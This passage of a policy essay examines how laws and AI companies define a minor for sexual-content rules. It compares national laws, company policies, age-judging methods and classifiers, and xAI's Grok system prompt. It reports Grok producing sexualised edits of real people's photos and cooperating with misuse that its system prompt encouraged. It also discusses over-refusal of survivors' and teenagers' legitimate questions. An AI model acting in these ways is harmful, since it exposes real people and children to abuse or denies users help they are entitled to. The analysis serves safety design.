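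This definition has reasonable persons judge whether the material is offensive, but it doesn't specify who judges whether a figure appears to be under 18. It also has no exception for adults who look younger, so a birth certificate showing that a performer is an adult doesn't by itself exclude the material.

The law covers a very wide range of media. Armstrong Legal's *Access or Possess Child Abuse Material* lists pictures, videos, written words or stories, and physical objects such as figurines. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Books, Cartoons and Dolls Can Amount to ‘Child Pornography’* makes the same point in its title. Both pages are law firms' guides for people facing charges, so they are better evidence of the law's wording than of how often prosecutors use it against fiction.

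### Japan's focus on real children

Japan passed its main statute in 1999 and extended it in 2014 to punish possession. It defines a child as a person under 18 but doesn't ban images of invented children. Lawmakers left manga and anime out of the 2014 amendment after publishers and artists objected.

In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court confirmed this focus in a case about computer graphics that a man had made from old photographs. The Court held that the law requires a picture of a child who really existed, and that the child need not still be under 18 when someone makes the new image. The law can therefore protect an adult survivor whose childhood pictures someone reworks, but it does not cover wholly invented figures. General obscenity law still applies to drawings and writing, though the characters' age is not part of its test.

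### The laws side by side

| Law | Age line | Test | Whose impression of age | Drawings | Written text | Is proof of adulthood a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, photographs and pseudo-photographs | 18 | Actual age for photographs, impression for pseudo-photographs | Not specified | Only if derived from a photograph or pseudo-photograph | No | Yes for a real photograph |
| UK, other images | 18 | Predominant impression | Not specified | Yes | No | No |
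| UK, section 107 (not in force on 25 August 2026) | 16 | "Is, or is pretending to be" | Reasonable person | No | No, but captions count | Only for the participants |
| EU directive | 18 | "Appearing to be a child" or "realistic images" | Not specified | Only realistic ones | No | Each state may choose |
| Canada | 18 | "Is or is depicted as being" | Reasonable observer | Yes | Yes, if the act described would be an offence | Not by itself |
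| Australia | 18 | "Is, or appears to be"; "implied to be" for descriptions | Not specified | Yes | Yes | No exception in the definition |
| Japan | 18 | A real child | Not relevant | Only if they reproduce a real child | No | Yes |

### One performer, four results

Suppose a 24-year-old performer who looks 16 appears in a sexually explicit photograph, and nothing in the picture or its caption mentions age.

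In the UK the photograph is probably lawful. For a real photograph, the 1978 Act depends on the person's actual age, and the performer is 24. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) describes an amendment, debated in the Lords in December 2025, that would have extended the Act to cases where the person depicted is an adult, which suggests that the Act didn't already cover them. There is some doubt about the 2009 Act because its definition of an image excludes indecent photographs "of a child", so on a literal reading it still includes a photograph of an adult, and the impression test applies. But Parliament designed the offence for non-photographic images, and a prosecution on this basis seems unlikely. Section 107 wouldn't apply either, because it covers people pretending to be under 16 and the performer is pretending to be 16. If the performer were pretending to be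 15, it could apply, and only the participants, not a viewer or a website, could rely on their real ages.

In the EU, the photograph meets the definition because the performer appears to be a child. Article 5(7) lets each member state decide whether it is a crime, so the same file could be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

In Canada, the photograph is illegal if a reasonable observer would perceive the performer as under 18, unless another defence applies. A copy of the performer's passport doesn't change what that observer would perceive. In Australia, the performer "appears to be" under 18, so the photograph is illegal if reasonable persons would also find it offensive.

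If an image generator made the same picture without a performer, most of the differences would disappear, because the four laws differ mainly in how much a real adult's birth date counts, and a synthetic person has none. The UK treats the picture as a pseudo-photograph and applies the impression test. The EU's exemption for real adults does not apply, though a state could still exempt private use. The result in Canada and Australia is the same as before. None of these laws treats a user's statement in the prompt that an invented person is 19 as proof of age.

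### The strictest common rule

A service that operates worldwide will usually find it simpler to adopt one rule strict enough for every country than to apply each country's law to the users there. The service can't be sure where a user is, and an image that is lawful in one country can within seconds reach another where it is illegal. Separate rules would also require separate classifiers and separately trained reviewers, who would have to judge whether an invented face looks 15 or 17. A strict rule is also safer, because wrongly refusing a request annoys a customer, while wrongly accepting one could be a serious crime in Canada.

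A single rule strict enough for all these countries would prohibit sexual content about anyone who is, appears to be or is presented as under 18, in any medium and regardless of the age the user declares. OpenAI's ban is roughly similar.

No country in the table has that rule. It combines Australia's treatment of implied age, Canada's and Australia's coverage of text, and the UK's treatment of figures with mixed features. It also tends to lose the exceptions that make each law tolerable in its own country, so it ends up stricter than any of the laws it combines. Canada protects art with a legitimate purpose, the UK exempts classified films, and EU states may exempt private images or real adults. A court can apply these exceptions after hearing evidence, but a filter has only a request and a draft output.

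This leads to refusals of lawful requests where the user's own law is narrower. An American novelist may lawfully write a sexual scene between two 17-year-olds if the book isn't obscene, and a Japanese artist may draw characters that would be illegal in Australia, but both would get a refusal. So would some adults who look young, even in an EU state that lets performers rely on their real age. None of these users can vote on the foreign laws that limit what they can make, and a company seldom tells them which law led to a refusal.

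For photorealistic images, applying the strictest rule worldwide is a fairly small burden on users. The UK, the EU, Canada and Australia already reach much the same result for synthetic persons, and a lenient rule in one market would allow pictures that investigators elsewhere can't tell from photographs of real children. The case for a worldwide rule is weaker for written fiction. The UK's image offences, the EU directive and Japan's child-protection law don't cover it, Canadian law covers only part of it, and a story can't be mistaken for a record of a real child's abuse in the way a picture can. A company that wants to restrict users less could keep one worldwide rule for realistic images and apply a looser one to text where local law permits. It would still need to know where its users are and accept some risk when they share what they write.

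## Choose the criterion: declared age, depicted traits or both

A company that sets its threshold at 18 must still decide whether its reviewers should judge an invented person by declared age, depicted traits or both. The large AI companies mostly leave this out of their published rules. Two smaller services that host AI-made characters have introduced tests based on appearance, with mixed results.

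### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, sets the firmest age line. It defines a minor as "any individual under the age of 18 years old, regardless of jurisdiction", so users can't rely on a lower age set by local law. The ban on sexualising minors extends to fiction and roleplay. But "individual" describes a real person more naturally than a fictional character, and the child-safety rules don't give reviewers a method for determining the age of a character who has no birth date.

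OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bans the "sexualisation of anyone under 18" and, in a separate line, "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". This version replaces the previous one on 20 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies*. The new text clarifies the protections for children and teenagers but doesn't add a test of apparent age.

OpenAI's separate *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave. Sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real", is the only content that the models must not produce in any circumstances, even when a user supplies the text and wants only a translation. The definition of a minor therefore matters more here than anywhere else in the document, yet the rule gives no age. In the accompanying example, the user gives a character's school year but no numerical age, and the model should refuse. OpenAI thus expects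 its models to infer age from a character's circumstances. It has updated the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the least specific. It bans content that "Relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation" but defines neither "child" nor "minor". The ban appears under a heading about dangerous and illegal activities, so a reader might reasonably look to local law for the age cutoff.

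These gaps matter less for Anthropic and Google because both also ban sexually explicit content about adults. Either company's rules would exclude a sexually explicit picture of the fictional 19-year-old, however old the figure looks. Age then matters mainly because Anthropic reports the CSAM it detects to the authorities. It can also matter when a company makes an exception, as Google may do for artistic or educational work. A service that allows adult sexual content has no such general ban, so its definition of a minor determines whether the user gets the picture.

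One such service is JanitorAI, an adults-only platform where users create characters and chat with them. Its *Minor Related Content* policy bans characters who are "coded, depicted, or described as minors", where "coded" means that details suggest youth without stating an age. JanitorAI removes images that appear to show someone under 18, whatever age the profile gives. It also treats a character as underage if the stated age is missing, vague or contradicted by other details. The ban also covers non-sexual content, so an underage character may appear only in the background, even in an ordinary family story.

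RM11, a membership platform where creators earn money from fans, requires AI-generated characters to have adult faces, body proportions, styling and surroundings. It may remove content that creates "any reasonable doubt about a character's age". Creators also may not present a character as a teenager, which, read literally, excludes any character with a stated age of 18 or 19. The fictional 19-year-old could therefore break this rule on stated age alone, regardless of appearance.

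| Policy | Age line | Invented people | Test of apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 18 everywhere | Covers fiction and roleplay | None |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Under 18 | Covers roleplay | None |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | No number in the rule | Covers fiction | None, though its example infers age from a school year |
| Google | No number | Not mentioned | None |
| JanitorAI | Under 18 | Covers all characters | Yes, for images and text |
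| RM11 | 18 or older, and not a teenager | Covers AI characters | Yes, with removal on reasonable doubt |

OpenAI has also asked lawmakers for clearer definitions. Its *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) urges US states to cover synthetic depictions "without requiring unrealistic proof standards", but doesn't propose a test for the age of a synthetic person, so legislators would still have to choose one.

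### Three rules and four cases

Suppose a service has two pieces of evidence about an invented person, a declared age and a set of depicted traits.

The service could judge by declared age alone and refuse if it is under 18. It could judge by depicted traits alone and refuse if they suggest someone under 18. Or it could refuse if either points to a minor.

| Stated age | Appearance | Declared age decides | Depicted traits decide | Either one is enough |
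|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Adult | Minor | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minor | Adult | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Minor | Minor | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The choice of rule matters only when the stated age and the appearance conflict. A service could refuse only when both indicate a minor, but it would then allow every conflicting case, including a figure who looks like a child but has an adult age in the caption, which is the case that worries child-protection groups most.

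Many requests state no age, so a rule based only on declared age needs a default. JanitorAI treats a missing age as underage, which is practical for a character profile that the creator fills in once. An image service could do the same for sexual requests, but users would soon routinely state an adult age, so the stated age would provide little information.

### When declared age decides

Declared age is an attractive criterion because it is predictable. Users know in advance what will be allowed, and an adult character with a youthful face is treated like any other adult. Another argument applies to written fiction, where the author decides the facts about her characters. If a novel gives the heroine's age as 24, no outside evidence can refute it.

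Users can state any age with no effort. A stated age is useful evidence only if people with different aims would give it at different rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of users who want a picture of an adult state an adult age, and that 90% of those who want a picture of a minor do too, because they know the rule. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If one requester in 1,000 wants a picture of a minor, the proportion among those who state an adult age is still about 0.95 in 1,000.

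A stated age under 18 is much better evidence. Suppose that 5% of users who want a minor state such an age, and that 0.1% of users who want an adult do so through a typing error. The ratio is now 50, which raises the same one in 1,000 to nearly one in 20. Rarer typing errors would raise it further. It is therefore consistent for a service to believe users who say that a figure is a minor but not rely on users who say that a figure is an adult. An age that a user changes after a refusal deserves even less weight.

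The argument that authors decide their characters' ages also has limits. Readers judge a character's age from everything in a story, so if the author states an adult age but gives the character a young child's life, most readers will see a young child. The argument is even weaker for pictures, because the stated age doesn't appear in the image.

Requiring a stated adult age can still be useful, because the statement works as an instruction to the model and may make an adult portrayal more likely, though it doesn't prove that the output depicts an adult. JanitorAI accepts a stated age only in a character's personality or scenario field, because the system doesn't reliably retain text from the title, tags or opening message.

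### When depicted traits decide

A user can't get around a rule based on depicted traits just by stating that a figure is an adult. The rule also depends on what later viewers will see, as the UK's impression test does. Its weakness is that it misses the case in the third row of the table, where the user says a figure is 16 but the picture shows someone who looks 25.

A defender of the rule could accept this result. The picture appears to show an adult, so investigators won't search for a child because of it, and on its own it doesn't present a child's body as sexual. The remaining harm would be normalisation, for which the evidence is weak.

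This is a fair point about an invented figure, but the figure may be a real person, and some 16-year-olds look 25. If the user has a real person in mind, or has uploaded her photograph, the stated age may be the service's only warning that she is a minor. The stated age may also appear in a caption to the picture, which Canadian courts can take into account when they decide how old the person is "depicted as being". Refusing also does little harm, since few people have a legitimate need for sexual content about someone they have just described as a minor.

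A rule based on traits alone is hard to define for text, because writers often convey age through a number or a school year without describing the body. If "traits" meant only physical ones, the rule would allow the example in OpenAI's Model Spec. The rule also has to count circumstances such as schooling. Once it does, it makes no sense to ignore a stated age, which is the most direct description of age a text can contain, so a sensible traits rule for text becomes the either-one rule.

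### When either one is enough

The either-one rule handles both mixed cases as a child-protection group would want, and it comes closest to the strictest common rule across national laws. JanitorAI and RM11 use versions of it. But it also refuses every adult whom either a declared-age rule or a traits rule would wrongly flag.

To apply both criteria to images, a service needs one check on the words and another on the picture. A developer can easily end up with only the first. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a moderation tool that screens text and images for harmful content, but the tool's category for sexual content involving people under 18 works only on text. A developer who relied on that category for an image service would in practice be applying a rule based on words alone, even if the service's published policy also covered depicted traits. OpenAI warns that the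 tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

### The fairness objection

The either-one rule's mistakes mainly affect adults with small builds or youthful faces, and adults whose growth conditions have left them with a child's height or with proportions unlike those of most adults. A woman of 30 who looks 16 will run into this mistake every time she asks for a character who resembles her. Saying that the character is 30 won't help, because the rule gives no weight to a stated adult age.

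A service that refuses to show a body like hers in a sexual context also insults her by treating her body as a child's. RM11 lists "Adult body proportions" among the features characters should have, and on a literal reading some adults with growth conditions don't have them. The policy doesn't mention these adults.

Tests based on circumstances can have the same effect. JanitorAI counts a reference to guardianship as a sign that a character is underage, but some disabled adults have legal guardians. It also bans portrayals in which a character loses full adult mental capacity, regardless of physical age. This ban may be defensible as a rule about consent, but losing capacity doesn't make a character a minor. Filing the rule under minor-related content encourages moderators to treat intellectually disabled adults as children.

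One reply is that a synthetic person is nobody in particular, so refusing to generate one wrongs no actual adult. The 30-year-old woman can still publish photographs of herself wherever the law allows, and her date of birth can show that she is an adult. This reply has some force for services that only generate invented people, but it fails for services that edit photographs users upload of themselves. It also doesn't address the insult, because a ban on every figure who looks like her affects how people like her are represented in the culture, even if she never asked for a picture.

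Another reply is that a wrong refusal harms an adult much less than a missed minor may harm a real child. This is a convincing reason to refuse in doubtful cases involving realistic images, but it doesn't excuse making the test cruder than necessary. OpenAI recommends human review in serious cases partly because it reduces false positives, and such review would help when an adult looks young.

A service can also narrow the traits that count. Height is a poor guide to whether someone is an adult, so a service could tell reviewers that a small build alone is never enough to treat a character as a minor. JanitorAI comes close to this for text. On its list, words about a small build matter mainly when a profile repeats them and also dwells on childlike behaviour. A story can include as many details of adult life as the character needs, such as a career or a divorce, and a reader will accept that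 a very short woman is 40. A single picture has less room for such details. A rule based on traits will still exclude adults whose faces look 16, and no choice of traits can prevent that without also letting through some figures who look like real 16-year-olds.

The objection is therefore a good reason for a service to limit which traits count as youthful and to offer real adults a way to prove their age, but not to accept a stated age for a realistic figure who looks like a minor. The arguments are more evenly balanced for text, for the same reasons that weaken the case for a worldwide rule on fiction.

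### Three ways out of the circle

The either-one rule still depends on the phrase "appears to be a minor", which is circular unless the company explains how to apply it. The company can list the traits that count, ask a panel of observers, or use an ordinary observer's judgment as the standard.

A list of indicators avoids circular reasoning only if reviewers can recognise each item without first deciding whether the character is a minor. Some of JanitorAI's items meet this condition. For example, two moderators should agree on whether a profile places a character in compulsory schooling or leaves out her age. But a moderator has to know what a child is like before she can call behaviour childlike. RM11's "Mature facial structure" likewise requires reviewers to judge whether a face looks adult, which is the kind of judgment the list was supposed to replace.

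Even a list of clear items doesn't settle how many must be present or how much each one counts. A school uniform might be a costume, and an adult might live with her parents. JanitorAI objects to "excessive" emphasis on some traits without saying how much is excessive, and it says its list is incomplete. As a fallback, it tells creators to leave out the stated age and consider whether the description gives the "overall impression of being a minor". This resembles the UK's predominant impression test and leaves just as much to judgment, but it is useful as a procedure because a company can hide the declared age from its reviewers and an auditor can check that it did. Which words should count as indicators is a matter for text screening.

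A company can avoid the circular definition by using a panel. It shows a figure to several people who don't know the figure's declared age and asks each of them how old it looks in years. They judge from their experience of real people, whose ages do have a definition. The figure counts as a minor if enough of them give an age below 18. This defines apparent age by how people respond to a picture, much as one could define "red" by what people with normal sight report in daylight.

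The company has to choose how many observers must agree, and the choice has large effects. Suppose 30% of all possible observers would put a certain figure under 18, and a panel of five answers independently. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the panel classes the figure as a minor:

| Observers who must say "under 18" | Chance that the panel classes the figure as a minor |
|---|---|
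| At least one of five | 83% |
| At least two of five | 47% |
| At least three of five | 16% |

The same picture is very likely to fail under one standard and likely to pass under another, and nothing about the picture determines which standard is right. Requiring fewer votes to refuse a picture protects more minors but also blocks more pictures of adults. If only 5% of observers would judge a figure to be under 18, a panel that needs only one vote to refuse would reject it 23% of the time.

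With a majority rule, two separate panels of five would also disagree about the first figure about 27% of the time. Two panels of a hundred would almost always agree, but no service can assemble a hundred people for each picture. A company would instead have panels label a sample of pictures, use those labels to train or test a classifier, and run the classifier on the rest.

A company can measure its panel's typical error by testing it on ordinary photographs of real people whose ages the company knows. The test measures how well the panel judges real faces, but not invented ones. The company still has to decide who sits on the panel, since people who rarely meet adults with growth conditions may misjudge their ages.

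The third option is to judge a character's age as an ordinary observer would, a standard taken from US and Canadian law. A company applying it disregards a user's private belief that a character is an adult and a specialist's opinion about bone structure. A reviewer can explain a decision by describing what an ordinary observer would see, and a second reviewer can consider an appeal.

The ordinary-observer test gives a filter almost nothing to check in advance, because "ordinary observer" has two meanings. If it means the average viewer, the company needs a panel to find out what average viewers think. If it means a careful and fair-minded person, the reviewer has to decide what such a person *ought* to conclude. The second meaning is vaguer but fairer to adults who look young, because a fair-minded observer knows that such adults exist and doesn't treat a small build as proof of childhood.

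The company must also specify how sure the observer has to be. The US federal definition requires that an ordinary person "would conclude" that the picture shows an actual minor. RM11 can act on reasonable doubt, which here counts against the creator instead of protecting the accused as it does in a criminal trial. If half of observers would put a realistic figure at 17 and the other half at 20, the federal standard probably doesn't cover the picture, but RM11 could remove it at once.

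### A wording that combines them

Each way out suits a different part of the rule. Declared minority needs no observer at all. Clear indicators work well for text, a panel works best for realistic images, and the ordinary observer is most useful on appeal. A company that allows adult sexual content could write:

> We refuse sexual content about any person, real or invented, if the request, caption, profile or text gives an age under 18 or a fact from our published list that implies one. We also refuse it if the person appears to be under 18, whatever age the user states. A person appears to be under 18 if the agreed number of our reviewers, who do not see the stated age, vote that they are. A small build alone is not enough for that judgment. On appeal, a second reviewer asks what a careful, fair-minded observer would conclude.

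Under this wording, the fictional 19-year-old fails if enough reviewers judge the figure to be under 18, whatever age the prompt states. The company still has to decide how many votes are enough. It may also want to require an apparent age well above 18 to allow for errors. Drawn characters need separate treatment because observers have no real people of that shape to compare them with.

The sentence about small builds also creates a problem when the face is turned away or out of frame and size is the main clue to age. Reviewers who follow the instruction would have to answer that they can't tell, and a rule that counted only votes for "under 18" would allow the picture. For realistic sexual images, the company should count "can't tell" as a vote for under 18. This will lead to some of the refusals for adults with small builds that the sentence was meant to prevent, but only when the picture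 shows too little of the person to establish in another way that they are an adult.

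## Screen written requests and generated text

Software can easily find a stated age under 18, but much of the wording that suggests a minor doesn't include an age. This *youth-coded language* may refer to school, parents or a stage of life. The same words appear in many harmless requests, so a service has to decide how strongly each one suggests a minor.

### What a keyword filter does

A keyword filter blocks any text that contains a word or phrase on its list. It is fast, costs little to run, and gives the same result every time, and an auditor can see why it blocked something. But its designers have to decide in advance what each word indicates, which usually depends on the surrounding words.

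"Teenage" covers ages 13 to 19, so it includes some adults. English speakers often call grown women girls, and somebody's daughter may be 50. Teachers, parents and adults planning a reunion all use school words in their requests. The number 16 could be a character's age or a bus route. A filter that blocked all these terms would refuse a lot of ordinary writing, but ignoring them would miss most minors whose age the user doesn't state.

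A list also covers only the wording and languages its designers thought of. Companies have good reason to keep such lists secret, because people who know what is on a list can avoid those terms, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the list works.

### One word in two contexts

Suppose a service receives 100,000 non-sexual requests and 100,000 sexual ones, each about a person whose age the user doesn't state. In this invented example, 20% of the non-sexual requests and 1% of the sexual ones are about minors. In both groups, users write "teenage" in 10% of requests about minors and 0.5% of requests about adults, so the word is 20 times as common when the person is a minor.

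| | Non-sexual requests | Sexual requests |
|---|---|---|
| About minors | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| About minors and containing "teenage" | 2,000 | 100 |
| About adults | 80,000 | 99,000 |
| About adults and containing "teenage" | 400 | 495 |
| Chance that the person is a minor, given the word | 2,000 / 2,400 = 83% | 100 / 595 = 17% |

The service should answer a non-sexual request even though the person in it is probably a minor, because the rule doesn't forbid anything in the request. The person in a sexual request is probably an adult, but a 17% chance of producing sexual content about a minor is too high, so the service should still refuse.

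The threshold for refusing a request depends on how harmful each error is. If missing a minor is *k* times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult, the service should refuse whenever the chance of a minor exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 20, a low value for realistic images, the threshold is about 5%.

"Girl" is much weaker evidence. If users write it in 30% of sexual requests about minors and 15% of those about adults, it raises the chance that a request is about a minor only from 1% to 2%, which is below the limit. If the request also includes a detail about school that is ten times as common in sexual requests about minors as in those about adults, and the two clues are independent, the chance rises to 17%, the same as for "teenage". Real clues to youth tend to occur together, so treating them as independent overstates the chance, but a service that dismisses each clue separately will miss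 their combined effect.

The answer for "teenage" also depends on how people use the word. If it appeared in 5% of sexual requests about adults instead of 0.5%, perhaps because users had 18- and 19-year-olds in mind, the chance that a sexual request containing it was about a minor would fall to 2%. The service would then refuse on that word alone only if it considered a missed minor about 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal. These rates may differ between languages and products, so a company needs to measure them on its own traffic.

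### xAI's instructions to Grok

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has relied partly on a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains the thinking behind it. A model sees little context and often can't distinguish malicious intent from curiosity, so xAI instructed Grok to decline only queries that demonstrate "clear intent" to cause severe harm, including child sexual exploitation.

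*Safety Instructions* (pre63, 2025) is a GitHub user's copy of the Grok 4 prompt. According to this copy, xAI bars help with queries that "clearly intend" to create CSAM, "including any fictional depictions", but tells the model to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage". xAI publishes its consumer prompts in a public repository, which is better evidence than a user's copy. The model card confirms the clear-intent standard but doesn't quote the line about "teenage" and "girl", so the evidence for that line is weaker.

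The line is correct about English usage but fails as a rule for sexual requests, mainly because "necessarily" sets the wrong test. In the worked example, "teenage" did not even make a minor likely, yet refusing was still right. xAI hasn't said how certain "clear" is. If it means 90% certainty, the standard makes sense only for a company that considers wrongly flagging an adult nine times as bad as missing a minor.

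The standard also depends on what the user intends, although the protective purpose of an age rule depends on who is depicted. One user may have a 19-year-old in mind and receive a story about a character any reader would take for 15. Another may want a character who is a minor but never say so. Neither user has shown clear intent, and the finished text is better evidence than a guess about their motives.

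xAI's other example of an unfair assumption in the same list is that AI-generated invoices "are not necessarily fraudulent". Both lines warn the model against needless suspicion, and for most requests that is good advice. But a mistaken assumption about an invoice and a mistaken assumption about a child in a sexual story do very different amounts of harm, and the instruction makes no allowance for this. It doesn't distinguish a sexual request from a history essay about teenage soldiers either.

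The problem is worse when the text is a prompt for an image. A sentence can leave a person's age open, but an image generator has to draw a particular face, and the word "teenage" will probably make that face look young.

xAI did have a reason for the line. The same prompt permits fictional sexual content about adults, and a model that took every "girl" for a child would refuse a lot of it. The prompt was also not the only safeguard, because xAI ran separate model-based filters that reject requests for CSAM before Grok answers them. Those filters may have caught requests that the instructions would have let through. The model card doesn't explain how they determine a character's age.

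The instructions also don't prove what Grok wrote. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that a system prompt is evidence of what developers intend but only a weak guarantee of what a model does, because the same instruction can have different effects in different contexts and models. Grok began producing sexualised edits of real people's photographs in December 2025, as *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) describes, but for the same reason that episode doesn't establish what this one line did. The wording still matters to some extent, since xAI found that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced how often Grok 4 answered harmful queries.

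### Later versions of the instructions

xAI has kept the clear-intent standard. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the policy as refusing requests with "a clear intent to violate the law", and a third party's summary of that model's prompt, *Grok 4.1*, has similar wording about users "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". For written fiction, a standard tied to the law is weaker than a ban on fictional depictions, because in the US a sexual story about a minor is often illegal only if it is obscene. A user who asks for one may not intend to break any law.

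Another third-party summary, *Grok 4.2*, describes a prompt under which the model declines if it becomes "explicitly clear" that the user is requesting sexual content of a minor. The test now covers the content requested as well as the user's criminal purpose, which is an improvement, but "explicitly clear" requires at least as much certainty as before. The summary doesn't include the line about "teenage" and "girl", but that doesn't prove xAI removed it.

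The same prompt has Grok interpret ambiguous queries non-sexually. This is sensible because if that interpretation is wrong, the user gets a harmless answer and can rephrase. It doesn't help when the request is plainly sexual and only the age of the person described is in doubt, which is when an age rule is most needed.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a side effect of better instruction-following. In an automated audit, when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, against 16% for Grok 4. The audit covered misuse in general and not child safety. It does suggest that a lenient line in a prompt can do more damage as models become more obedient.

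A company that allows adult sexual content could replace the line about the two words with something like this:

Words such as "teenage" and "girl" do not settle a person's age. The model should answer nonsexual requests normally. For a sexual request, it should consider together everything in the conversation that suggests an age, and refuse if there is a real possibility that the person is under 18, even if an adult is more likely. A stated adult age does not cancel other details.

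"Real possibility" is vague too. The company would have to define it with worked examples, then measure the probability at which the model starts to refuse.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A text classifier is a model that scores how likely a passage is to belong to some category, such as sexual content. Developers usually train it on examples that people have labelled. Unlike a keyword filter, it can use word order, negation and the rest of the passage, so it can learn to treat "teenage" differently in a housing report than in an erotic story.

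The amount of text a classifier processes matters as much as the classifier's quality. In a long roleplay, a character's school year may come up early and sexual content much later, and neither message breaks the rule by itself. OpenAI therefore combines checks on individual prompts with "context-aware classifiers" and monitoring for abuse, and concedes that even the most advanced systems aren't foolproof. Checking the whole conversation at every turn takes more computing time. A system can use less by storing any evidence about a character's age when it first appears and applying it to every later message.

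A service can then combine two scores, one for sexual content and one for signs that a person is a minor. It refuses when the first is high and the second exceeds a fairly low limit, and it ignores the second when nothing in the conversation is sexual. Separate scores let the company lower the limit on the second score for explicit requests without refusing more homework questions. They also help an auditor see which half of the rule failed. Both scores must concern the same person. Otherwise, a classifier that looked for both signals anywhere in a manuscript would flag a novel with a sex scene between a married couple and, three chapters later, their ten-year-old's birthday party.

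The service should run the same check on the text it generates. Even when a request leaves a character's age open, the story can reveal it through details the model has to add, such as a home, a job or a classroom. The service can then judge the age from the story instead of guessing what the user meant. Holding back each passage until the classifier has checked it can delay the answer, but that delay is acceptable in the few conversations that are sexual.

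Smaller developers don't have to build all this themselves. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* refers them to outside suppliers of text classifiers and mentions Thorn's Safer, a widely used product with a classifier for signs of grooming. That classifier looks for an adult's attempts to gain a child's trust for sexual purposes, so it may be of little use for judging the age of an invented character. OpenAI has released teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies text according to a written policy supplied by the developer. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt these policies and combine them with other safeguards. A company can then revise its definition of a minor without retraining the model, though the classifier's decisions will be unclear if the definition is vague.

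Human reviewers can judge cases that classifiers can't, such as irony or a survivor's memoir that reads like fiction. But reviewers who see only flagged conversations, as at OpenAI, can't catch the minors the classifier missed. To estimate how many it misses, a company would have to sample unflagged conversations, and users may reasonably object to strangers reading them.

### What the published figures cover

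xAI has published the most specific results, though they measure refusals in general and not the judgment of age. For Grok 4 it built a test of several thousand harmful queries in six languages and had another model grade the answers. Grok answered 0.00 of them, a rounded rate that means fewer than one in 200. When testers added text designed to defeat the safeguards, the rate was at most 0.01. But the test consisted only of queries "demonstrating clear intent", the very cases that the instructions tell Grok to refuse. It contained none of the ambiguous requests to which the line about "teenage" and "girl" applies.

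xAI reused this test for Grok 4.20, with rates between 0.00 and 0.02. Each query was a single message, so the results don't cover evidence that builds up over a conversation. xAI gave no separate figure for child safety in either case. It did report on its input filter for Grok 4.20, but only for direct requests about chemical and biological knowledge.

Neither OpenAI's account of its safeguards nor Anthropic's guidance gives an error rate for text classifiers. Companies more often publish the number of reports they make. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI's Fernández (2026) wrote that the company had sent NCMEC over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026, roughly three times the 2025 daily rate. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold for reporting. These counts don't show what share of violations xAI catches or how many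 reported users had done nothing wrong. Fernández promised continued investment in detection but didn't discuss Grok's written instructions.

### Refusing legitimate conversations

Many people have good reasons to write about minors and sex together. A 14-year-old asks whether her period is normal, a father asks how to respond to something his son has told him, a nurse needs guidance on examining a child who may have been abused, and a journalist wants a summary of a trial. A survivor may be trying to write for the first time about the abuse she experienced when she was nine.

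Better evidence of age doesn't help these users, because the survivor already states her age at the time and the nurse gives the patient's. A rule that combines a sexual signal with an age signal will flag both with high confidence. The classifier has to distinguish text that discusses sex from text that sexualises a person, that is, presents them as an object of sexual interest. It can learn this distinction only if its training examples include many medical questions, memoirs and court reports labelled as acceptable. If every example that mentions a child and sex is labelled a violation, the classifier will learn to flag any mention of the subject.

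Wrongly refusing a teenager's question about contraception or a survivor's account of abuse is also more serious than wrongly refusing an adult an erotic story. The teenager may turn to a worse source. A survivor who gets a warning about prohibited content is in effect classed with the people who abused her. If the service also bans or reports her account, she may lose her draft and have to explain herself to the police. So when a text could be a disclosure of abuse, the service should never ban or report the account on a classifier's score alone. A trained person should read the text first.

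In many of these cases the service has a better option than refusing. pre63's copy of the Grok prompt has the model give high-level answers to general questions about disallowed activities. This approach also works for news summaries, which can explain the charges and the verdict without describing the abuse. It works less well for medical questions, because a nurse may need precise anatomical detail. Survivors shouldn't have to make their accounts vaguer to get help with them, but the model can help with structure and tone without adding sexual detail.

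Companies seldom publish how often their models wrongly refuse requests. xAI aims to avoid "over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries", but its refusal tests measure only how often Grok answers harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing for both unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers, and repeating both tests whenever a developer changes the prompt. For an age rule, a test for unnecessary refusals is fairly easy to build, because companies can legally collect and keep sex-education questions and news reports without special permission.

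## Judge apparent age in images with reviewers and classifiers

A written request can state that a fictional character is 19, but once the image is generated, a reviewer or software has to judge how old the figure looks before the service can apply its rule. The software is usually an *age estimator*, a model that outputs an age or age range for a person in an image. Neither people nor software can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and it isn't obvious what a correct answer would be for an invented figure.

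### How reviewers work

TP's *Age Determination* is one of the few public guides to this work. TP, a moderation contractor then called Teleperformance, wrote it in 2024 with the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, Thorn and Aylo, which runs adult websites. The guide is for platforms that host users' photographs and videos, so it mostly concerns real people.

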